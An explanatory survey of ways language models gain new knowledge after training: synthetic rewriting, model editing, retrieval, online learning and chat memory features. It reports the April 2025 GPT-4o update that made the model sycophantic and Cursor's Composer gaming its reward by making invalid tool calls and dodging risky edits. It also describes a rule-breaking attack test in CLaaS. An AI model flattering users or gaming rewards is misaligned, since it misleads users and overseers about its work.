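If each independent rewriting of a corpus has a 1% chance of stating a particular deducible fact, the chance that the fact has appeared at least once reaches 63% after 100 rewritings. If the chance per rewriting is 0.01%, reaching 63% takes 10,000. A corpus contains both easy and hard deductions, so accuracy rises gradually over a wide range of synthetic corpus sizes and levels off when no deducible facts remain to be added.

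Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *SPA*, rewriting 200 short Wikipedia passages using seven fixed instructions, such as to explain the text like a teacher or work out its implications. A model with 7 billion weights initially answered 31.3% of questions about the passages correctly. Its accuracy rose to 58.2% after training on five rewritings per passage, 70.7% with 27, and 91.3% with 3,200. The last score nearly matches the original model's when it could see the passages.

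Plain paraphrasing at the same scale reached 86.9%, so varied wording may provide most of the benefit for questions whose answer is a phrase in the passage. The method also helped with inference, raising the same model's score from 60.9% to 86.6% on questions that require combining information from several news articles.

The computing cost is modest. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its most expensive run, with 700 million tokens, would take 18.5 hours on one H100 processor at full speed. That is $37 at $2 an hour, though real runs are slower. The researchers mixed in general text to limit forgetting, but left a fuller study of the problem to later work.

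### Editing a stored association

Model editing tries to change one fact without further training on text. Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME, in 2022. To find where a model stores the fact that Voss is the chief executive of Halden Marine, they would run the prompt "The chief executive of Halden Marine is" and record the network's activity. They would then add random noise to the company's name, so that the model no longer answers "Voss", and restore the recorded activity at one layer and one token at a time. If restoring the activity at a location brings the answer back, that location helps to carry the association. Restoration usually had the strongest effect at the last token of the name, in the middle layers' feed-forward networks, which process each token separately.

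ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a network as a lookup table. The company's name produces a key $k$, and $Wk$ is the stored value. ROME searches for a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Okafor", then changes the matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs them less. Without $C$, if $k$ is (1, 0), the edit doesn't affect a name with the key (0, 1), but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change intended for Halden Marine.

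A later method, MEMIT, makes many edits at once. AlphaEdit allows only changes that don't affect a sample of keys to be preserved. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that this protection is only approximate because the sample is finite.

Researchers usually test an edit by checking whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether unrelated answers stay the same. An edit can pass all these checks without updating the facts that follow from it. If an edit changes the chief executive of Halden Marine from Voss to Okafor, the model may name Okafor but still give Voss's university when asked where the head of Halden Marine studied. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues introduced MQuAKE, a test made up of such questions, and found that edited models which recalled the changed facts well failed badly on questions that depended on those facts.

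*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports better results from training on stories about the new fact and on multi-step questions. This method is closer to synthetic continued pretraining than to editing a single stored fact.

### The damage from many edits

Small side effects add up when a developer makes one edit after another. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 successive edits, three of the five scored no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. All the edits still worked, and the usual check of unrelated facts showed no problem. *Moir* (2026) explains that this check uses facts of the same kind as the edited ones, so it can't detect damage to other abilities. *Moir* also cites experiments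 in which successive MEMIT edits reduced a model's score on mathematics problems to zero.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the collapse to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices. General abilities depend heavily on these directions, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting these directions preserved much of the models' ability through up to 20,000 edits. Repeated editing can also erase older edits; in the examples in *HiEdit* (2026), competing methods often lost the earliest ones first.

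Whether edits are made together or one after another seems to matter more than how many there are. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that 10,000 edits made in one batch still worked, while successive editing did far worse. It introduces a way of editing in sequence that gives exactly the same result as a single batch. A developer could also keep a list of all corrections and apply the whole list to the original weights whenever a new one is added.

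### Indexing, search and insertion

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a typical system in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. To build the index, a program cuts the documents into chunks of 1,000 tokens. Each chunk repeats 300 tokens of its neighbor, so a sentence near a cut is less likely to lose its context. A small network then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning.

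When a user asks who runs Halden Marine, the program turns the question into an embedding too and finds the 20 chunks whose embeddings are most similar to it. A slower model reads the question together with each chunk and picks the best four. The program places these in the context window before the question, and the language model uses them to answer. Other systems search by keyword, which is useful for rare names and product codes, or combine both methods.

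To record Okafor's appointment, someone only has to add the announcement to the retrieval index and remove outdated pages. The model can then immediately say who holds the post, say which post Okafor holds, and show the user the source. Its other knowledge is unaffected.

### Retrieval compared with training

In an early comparison, Ovadia and colleagues (2023) found that retrieval consistently did better than continued training on raw text, for both old and new facts. Yang, Song and colleagues got a similar result with multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which their models had not seen in pretraining. Mistral-7B initially scored 27.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Training on the articles raised its score to 32.0%, while retrieval raised it to 65.4%. Training on questions and answers raised it to 81.3%, but this gave the model practice with other questions about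 the same passages.

Training on rewritten text has since caught up with retrieval. The table shows percent accuracy for models with about 8 billion weights. The first row comes from Yang, Band and colleagues. The other rows come from Han, Kim and colleagues, who trained on a mix of rewritten documents, questions and explained answers.

| Documents and model | Retrieval | Training on rewritten text | Both |
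|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles, Llama 3 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 62.6 |
| Stories and articles, Llama 3.1 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Stories and articles, Qwen3 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Medical, Qwen3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Financial, Llama 3.1 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Financial, Qwen3 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Some of the differences between training and retrieval are small. The financial test has only 150 questions, so Qwen3's 3.3-point loss there is five questions. Combining training with retrieval did best in every row, and in the 2026 experiments it beat retrieval alone by an average of 5.9 points. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Storing documents in a model's weights loses a lot of their detail, but it helps the model reason across several passages and cope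 with irrelevant ones.

Using a model that is better at reading the retrieved text may help more than either method. In the first row, the search returned chunks from the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but Llama 3 got about 40% wrong. GPT-4, with the whole article in its context window, scored 86.1%.

### Where retrieval fails

The search can miss the passage that matters. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that cutting documents into chunks scatters the evidence, and that a fixed number of results may not include everything needed to answer a question. If the index still contains an old profile of Voss, the search may return that instead of the announcement, and the model will then repeat the wrong name. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this risk as shifting the reliability problem from the model to the search.

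Even when the model is given the right passage, its weights still bias it toward Voss. Anand measured this kind of conflict by comparing the probability of a model's remembered answer with that of the answer in a supplied passage. The balance should vary from fact to fact, because a model's memory is more reliable for some facts than for others. After 1,000 successive edits with LoRA, this variation shrank by 36% for unedited facts, while the MMLU score stayed the same. Editing can therefore make a model worse at using retrieval without changing its score on an ordinary knowledge test.

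Answering some questions requires information from the whole collection of documents. If a user asks how many of 300 suppliers changed their chief executive this year, four retrieved chunks can't contain the answer. The software would have to go through every document, or someone would have to keep a table of appointments for the model to query.

### Choosing a method

Retrieval is the best choice for Okafor's appointment and for most facts that change often or need a source. Training on rewritten text makes more sense for a stable body of knowledge that people use constantly, such as the manuals for a product line, especially if the answers depend on connections between documents. Editing is harder to recommend, but it could suit a short list of corrections, preferably applied in one batch, to a model that runs without access to documents.

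A combined system gives the most accurate answers in these tests, but it is harder to keep up to date. If Okafor leaves after the developer has trained the model on hundreds of rewritten texts that name her, adding a new document to the index will not be enough. Until the next round of training, every retrieved passage that names her successor will have to outweigh what the model learned about her.

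## Training a model while it is in use

Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed until they release the next version. If the weights changed after every conversation, a user could tell the assistant who had taken over a role at a company, and the model would retain the name in later conversations.

### Why released weights stay fixed

Each update can erase older abilities. Researchers have mostly tested remedies for this on one or a few new tasks, while an assistant may face thousands in a week. User feedback is also unreliable. Hostile users might corrupt a model on purpose, and well-meaning users may approve an answer because it is pleasant or because they missed a mistake in it.

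Private information is harder to protect in a model's weights than in notes. If a model that all customers share is trained on one company's unpublished sales figures, it might repeat them to a competitor. A product can delete a note immediately, but removing a fact from the weights means editing or retraining the model.

Separate weights for each customer would prevent such leaks but require much more storage. Olmo 3's 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so copies for 1,000 customers would need 64 terabytes. Providers would also lose the savings from running many customers' requests through one copy at the same time. A LoRA add-on with 0.8% as many weights would take about half a gigabyte per customer, but the developer would have to test each one.

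A fixed model also gives developers a stable version to test. Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, says that people trust a model with static weights because it should work today if it worked yesterday. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted by Transformer, warns that safety tests may stop being valid if a model keeps learning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) adds that such a system could gain dangerous capabilities after release. For example, a model that failed every hacking test in March might pass them in June, after three months of work on network security.

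### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback can harm a model even when the developer trains and tests the model before release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

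OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share $w$ of the total, the candid answer scores higher only when

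$$0.8(1-w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Training would favor candor with the ratings at 30% of the total and flattery with them at 40%.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update. The user trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers.

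By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and several changes may have contributed, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. OpenAI could recover quickly only because it still had an intact earlier version.

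### Cursor's training on live traffic

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains some of its models on how customers respond to them. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

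$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

The policy gradient needs data from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases an update, collects programmers' responses and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

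*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs automated tests before releasing the result. Cursor trains on live traffic because its simulated programming environments reproduce a computer well but not the person giving the instructions.

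In a trial with Composer 1.5, the rate at which customers kept the model's edits in their code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest given that one training cycle uses at least ten times as much language as a person takes in before adulthood. Composer learns while in use, but it is not sample-efficient, and one user's correction has almost no effect among billions of tokens.

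During training, Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool, so the model began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also avoided risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected the reward both times.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users than with a benchmark, because users notice when their work isn't getting done. This argument is more convincing for code, which has to run, than for conversation, where people may like a bad answer. Even for code, a new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 versions a year. Cursor could give only a few of them the kind of expert testing that hinted at GPT-4o's problem. Cursor's automated tests check for lost abilities,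 but Jackson and colleagues give no figures on forgetting.

Cursor called its approach unusual in 2025, when most other providers updated their models only every few months. OpenAI also used customers' ratings to train GPT-4o, but by its account, it updated the model in separate releases and tested each one first. Cursor relies on feedback from its coding agents, but AI Engineer notes in a summary of a 2026 talk that this doesn't establish that the company trains on every interaction.

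### CLaaS and its replay buffer

A single customer can't supply billions of tokens, and each live event happens only once. GRPO doesn't work here because it compares several attempts at the same problem. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) stores events in a replay buffer so that the model can train on them more than once, as DQN did for Atari games.

The buffer stores up to 512 recent examples, and the training program repeatedly draws random batches from it. The buffer drops an example after a set number of updates, because by then the model has changed too much since producing it. Training runs in the background on a LoRA add-on, and the software loads each new version of the add-on into the model while the model is in use.

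The test used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Its instructions contained several rules, and another model tried to make it break them, with three attempts per scenario and feedback after each. The 100 scenarios were split into five groups of 20. Without any learning, Qwen resisted 27.2% of the attacks. With feedback from earlier scenarios stored in its context window, its final score was 24.1%. The best version of CLaaS, which used the self-distillation method by Hübotter and colleagues that learns from written feedback, reached 75.2%. The final score includes scenarios used in training. On groups the model had not yet trained on, the average was 61.2%.

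Replay raised the final score from 45.3%, when the program dropped examples after one update, to 75.2%, when it kept them for 50. A policy-gradient method that learned only from pass or fail collapsed at 50 updates.

Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from the model's best score on each earlier group. Forgetting averaged 4.2 points for the best version of CLaaS and 8.9 for learning in context. The researchers did not test other abilities. After each failure, the feedback described the user's message as an attack, so the model might have become suspicious of ordinary requests too.

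### Training on self-written text

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and lists its implications, and a program trains a LoRA adapter on the list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write lists like the most useful of five written for each passage.

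The original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly, and training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Training on both the passage and the model's own lists raised it to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after two rounds. Using lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1 instead gave 46.3%.

Scoring a list takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to train and test a separate version of the model for each one. One round covers 50 passages with five lists each, so scoring the lists one at a time would take two to three hours. Scoring also requires questions with known answers, which are rarely available in an assistant's daily work. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage.

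As the model learned more passages in sequence, its scores on earlier ones gradually declined. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this to SEAL accepting updates without checking them first, and adds a check that rejects or scales down updates likely to cause too much forgetting.

### Self-distillation from examples

An example in its context window often lets a model do a task it otherwise couldn't. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to train the model's weights. A "student" copy of the model receives only a question and writes an answer. A "teacher" copy also receives an expert's answer and recalculates the probability of each token in the student's answer, as in the method by Hübotter and colleagues. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, training raises the student's probability toward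 60%.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains that the two methods differ mainly in the information the teacher gets. Hübotter and colleagues give it feedback such as an error message, while the other method gives it an expert's answer. In both, the student trains on its own answers, which limits forgetting. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the student's recent weights. A frozen teacher worked less well because it didn't improve with the student, and using the student's latest weights as the teacher made training unstable.

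Shenfeld and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the model's percent accuracy on three new tasks and its average on six tests of older abilities, which was 65.5 before training.

| New task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Older abilities, ordinary fine-tuning | Older abilities, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
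| Use of software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

One loss with self-distillation was larger than the averages suggest. After chemistry training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8. With ordinary fine-tuning, it fell from 74.3 to 35.3.

In another experiment, one model learned all three tasks in sequence and kept its skill at the earlier ones. After learning facts about natural disasters in 2025 by the same method, the model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 91% for the original model when given the right article.

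Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It depends on good in-context learning, so a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. It also needs expert answers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work.

### Weights that change at different speeds

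Test-time training temporarily changes a model's weights for a single task. The small networks built for ARC did this for each puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues tried it on ARC with a Llama model of about a billion weights, training a set of added weights on altered copies of each puzzle's examples. Without this training, the model solved none of the puzzles from the examples in its context. When it chose the alterations and training settings itself, 20% of its choices led to a correct answer. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% did. The test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because they could be solved with this kind of training. Temporary changes cause no lasting forgetting, but nothing the model learns carries over to the next puzzle.

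Google's Titans design, from December 2024, includes a small memory module that changes its weights whenever something surprising appears in the text, while the larger core stays frozen.

*Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, extends the idea to groups of weights that update at different speeds. Some change quickly to track the immediate context, others change slowly to store stable patterns, and the deepest stay mostly fixed. For example, one group might update every few hundred tokens and another every hundred thousand. A passing remark would then mainly affect the fast weights, while repeated information could gradually reach the slower ones.

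Hope, a prototype based on this design, has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. IBM reports that it predicted text better than a standard transformer and scored higher on common-sense questions. It was also better than some other designs at finding a fact hidden in a long text. But Google didn't test whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubts the method is enough to solve continual learning.

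Each of these projects measured forgetting differently, so their results don't show which method forgets least:

| Method | What changes | Training signal | Model size | Reported forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | All weights | Users' responses | Not stated | No figures |
| CLaaS | LoRA add-on | An automatic checker's feedback | 8 billion | 4.2 points on earlier scenarios |
| SEAL | LoRA add-on | Self-written text, scored with test questions | 7 billion | Gradual decline on earlier passages |
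| Self-distillation | All weights | Experts' answers | 7 billion | 0.1 to 1.0 points on general tests |
| Hope | Groups of weights, at different speeds | Incoming text | Up to 1.3 billion | Reduced, but not eliminated |

Liu says a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem to solve. CLaaS, SEAL and self-distillation depend on checkers, questions or answers that people prepared. Composer learns from ordinary work, but Cursor's engineers decide what counts as success and fix the reward when it fails.

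### Sutton and Javed's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. The company aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

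The "big world" hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating.

A delivery app that can store only one number illustrates the argument. Deliveries take 20 minutes in one district and 40 in another, so a fixed estimate of 30 is always wrong by 10 minutes. Suppose the app instead moves its estimate halfway toward the actual time after each delivery. When the driver switches from the fast district to the slow one, the errors are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 minutes, and they keep halving. After four deliveries they total 37.5 minutes, compared with 40 for the fixed estimate, and the difference grows with each further delivery in that district. Updating helps even though neither district has changed. A larger app could store a number for each district, but Sutton and Javed argue that no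 system is large enough to do this for the whole world.

Language models partly answer this argument, because a model with the last few delivery times in its context window can adjust its estimate without changing its weights. The hypothesis is therefore a good reason for an agent to keep adapting, but its weights have to change only if the context window and stored notes can't hold the information it needs.

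Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. He considers the problem a distraction for researchers. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic has some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems. Transformer's report of their statements includes no experiment that would settle the disagreement.

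Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". The results from SEAL are evidence against rejecting it entirely, since a model learned from text it wrote itself, although the new information came from the passages. Cursor's difficulty in simulating users more directly supports their point about simulators.

Cursor starts with a pretrained language model and trains it further on experience. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Composer 2.5 Upgrade Improves AI Coding Performance And Long-Running Task Execution* that Composer 2.5, a later version of Composer, started from the same open weights as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An agent that learned only from its own experience would first have to acquire the language and programming knowledge that Composer got from human text.

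## Memory features and what they retain

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry information from one conversation to the next by saving text notes, such as one about a date format, instead of changing the model's weights. The model therefore gains only what the notes can convey.

### From a remark to the next conversation

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves details during a chat and files them under topics, which the user can open, edit or delete. If a user mentions on Monday that an audit report is now due on 20 November instead of 13 November, Claude might save "Audit report due 20 November" under a topic about the audit. When the user opens a new chat on Tuesday and asks for a work plan, the software supplies the stored text with the request, so the model can plan around the right date. An older version merged all chats into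 one summary every 24 hours, so a change like this could reach new chats a day late.

The note may not include the reason the deadline moved. On paid plans, Claude can also search the old chats themselves. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and Claude's answer links to the chats it found.

ChatGPT does more of this work between conversations. Its original saved memories relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many past chats and keeps a summary of the user's work, preferences and plans up to date. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT looks for stored information only when doing so is likely to improve a response. A stored fact therefore may not reach the model.

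Gemini can also search a user's email, photos and other Google data. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that this material often exceeds the model's million-token window by orders of magnitude, so a step called context packing selects and condenses the relevant parts. If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel, the model might look up the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time and past restaurant reservations.

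Users can also write the stored text themselves. Anthropic introduced skills for Claude in October 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions, such as a company's procedure for checking invoices, and sometimes includes programs to run. Only its name and a short description stay in the context window, and the model opens the rest when a task needs it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists skills among the instructions that users can give Gemini.

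### Launch dates and current features

Gemini drew on past chats before ChatGPT did, gaining the feature in February 2025. At the time, ChatGPT could store general details but couldn't summarize an old conversation on demand, as Android Authority's *Gemini Advanced can now recall your past chats* (2025) pointed out. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated) dates ChatGPT's use of all past conversations to April 2025. Claude followed in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan*.

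| Product | First version | Later changes | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved facts: test in February 2024, launch in April 2024 | Past chats, April 2025; new background summary, June 2026 | Summary, saved facts, past chats, files and connected apps, depending on plan and region |
| Claude | Past chats, August 2025 | Memory for free users, March 2026 | Topics saved during chats; search of past chats on paid plans |
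| Gemini | Past chats for subscribers, February 2025 | Connected Google apps, January 2026; past chats for free users outside Europe, from February 2026 | Past chats, connected apps and an editable summary |

Google released Gemini's memory summary page in November, according to WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026). India TV News' *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool* reports that Google offered it first to paying subscribers in the United States.

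These products can hold the same fact in several places, which makes it hard to remove. Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete the memory entries made from it. To remove a saved fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the memory entry, the chat where the fact first came up and any other source that contains it. Google warned in March 2026 that deleting an email might not affect Gemini's answers for days.

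The products also leave some things out on purpose. By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive topics such as health, so a user with a food allergy may have to mention it in each new chat or change the setting.

### Compaction and searchable history

A long task can fill the context window within one session. Suppose a programming agent tries to fix a failing upload by raising a time limit. The fix doesn't work because another program closes the connection after 30 seconds, as the server log shows. When the window fills, the software replaces the session with a summary that contains only "raising the time limit did not help", so the agent no longer has the clue that would lead it to the other program.

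The losses add up over repeated compactions. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail from the previous one, the chance that it survives ten rounds is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a different method for Codex, the company's programming tool. Astra can keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. Its earlier messages and tool outputs also remain searchable, even if it took no notes on them. In the upload example, a search for "connection closed" could recover the log entry. The agent still has to identify the old log as potentially useful and choose search terms that match the entry.

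OpenAI introduced the feature in September 2026 as an experimental option and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. The announcement includes no comparison of it with ordinary compaction on the same tasks.

### Mem0's stored statements

Mem0, a memory system that Chhikara and colleagues described in 2025, is an example of a fact store. After each exchange, a language model receives the new messages, the ten or so messages before them and a summary of the conversation. The model extracts short statements worth keeping. From the remark about the audit, it might extract "The audit report is due on 20 November".

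The software turns the statement into an embedding and finds the most similar stored statements in the database. One of them is that the report is due on 13 November. The model then chooses one of four operations: add the new statement, update an old one, delete an old one that the new one contradicts, or do nothing. Here it should update the date. When the user later asks how much time is left, the software embeds the question, retrieves the closest statements and places them in the context window.

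This design reduces how much text the answering model has to read. In tests on long conversations, Mem0 gave the model about 1,800 tokens per question, compared with 26,000 for the whole conversation. But the system has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask. If the user explained that the client's warehouse count was late and the model extracted only the new date, the database won't contain the reason for the delay.

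### ACE's playbook

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) stores advice on how to do a task. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and tested it partly on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps in which an agent might have to split a bill among roommates.

ACE uses a language model in three roles. The generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context window and marks which entries helped or misled it. The reflector reviews the attempt and its result to identify what went right or wrong. The curator turns those lessons into new entries. For example, if an agent guessed who the roommates were from payment descriptions, the curator might add an entry with the instruction to check the phone's contacts instead.

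Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. An ordinary program merges new entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so the model never has to rewrite the whole document.

Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement after seeing full rewriting lower an agent's accuracy. In one AppWorld run, an earlier method had built up 18,282 tokens of notes, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes into 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no notes. With ACE, agents did better on later tasks than without a playbook.

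### Scores on recall tests

LoCoMo, introduced in 2024, contains questions about long conversations between two fictional people. LongMemEval, from the same year, has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. In its standard version, each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of chat history. Some questions require combining facts from several chats, and others depend on dates or on information that has changed. Some have no answer in the history, so the system should say that it doesn't know.

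| System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (2025) | LoCoMo | 66.9% |
| Whole conversation in the context window (2025) | LoCoMo | 72.9% |
| Letta, plain files with search (2025) | LoCoMo | 74.0% |
| Hindsight (2025) | LoCoMo | 89.6% |
| Hindsight (2025) | LongMemEval | 91.4% |
| Mastra's Observational Memory (2026) | LongMemEval | 94.9% |

The first three systems used the same small model, GPT-4o mini. Mem0 and the memory products it was compared with all did worse than giving the model the whole conversation. Letta, a company that makes agent software, then scored higher by storing the conversations in files and letting the agent search them. The other systems used newer models, which accounts for part of their lead. Mastra, another maker of agent software, got 84.2% on LongMemEval with the older GPT-4o and 94.9% with GPT-5 mini.

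OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory with questions that it writes and grades itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 version to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. On questions where the passage of time matters, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, which means about one in four answers was still wrong.

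Recall within the context window has improved too. In one of OpenAI's tests, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. When the conversation was 512,000 to a million tokens long, Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Recalling a fact and improving at a task

A recall test checks whether a system can retrieve earlier information when a question calls for it. Improving at a task means doing better on new cases with experience, and either can happen without the other. After brain surgery, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him practice tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before.

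Suppose an accountant corrects an assistant's judgement on 40 invoices. The assistant might be able to quote all 40 corrections and still misjudge the next invoice, because judging a new invoice requires working out what the earlier cases have in common. Similarly, on the sylvine data, the ordinary Qwen model did far worse than a random forest given the same examples. Perfect retrieval would not have helped it, because every example was already in its context window.

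For many requests, recalling a fact is all the improvement a user needs. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks which flash trigger to buy. With the diver's camera and underwater housing in memory, ChatGPT can recommend a compatible product instead of giving a general checklist. The model could already compare camera equipment and lacked only the facts about this diver.

### Where notes fall short

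Some skills are hard to put into words. Patel compared learning from notes to teaching the saxophone by letting one student try, sending that student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next beginner. No instructions would be good enough, because players learn by adjusting their breath and fingers to what they hear. An accountant may likewise weigh 20 small signs in an invoice without knowing how much each one counts. The full rule might fit on one page, but the accountant can't write it down, so an assistant would have to work it out from cases.

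Notes also go out of date. In an example from OpenAI, someone who has returned from Singapore asks for takeout and gets a list of Singapore restaurants open at 5:19 a.m. ChatGPT's background process can correct the note about the trip because the trip had a date, but it can't correct a note when nobody has mentioned the change. Venkatachary warns that Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.

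Wrong conclusions are harder to notice, since a note usually doesn't show how well supported it is. Gemini might find a receipt for heavy metal tickets and infer that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a gift for a brother. Agents can make similar mistakes about their work. If a test passes after an agent restarts a server, it may write "always restart the server first", even though the restart had nothing to do with the result. ACE's counts of helpful and harmful entries don't solve this, because an unnecessary step looks helpful whenever the task succeeds. Zhang and colleagues also found that without reliable feedback, such as correct answers or the results of running a program, a model could perform worse with a playbook than without one.

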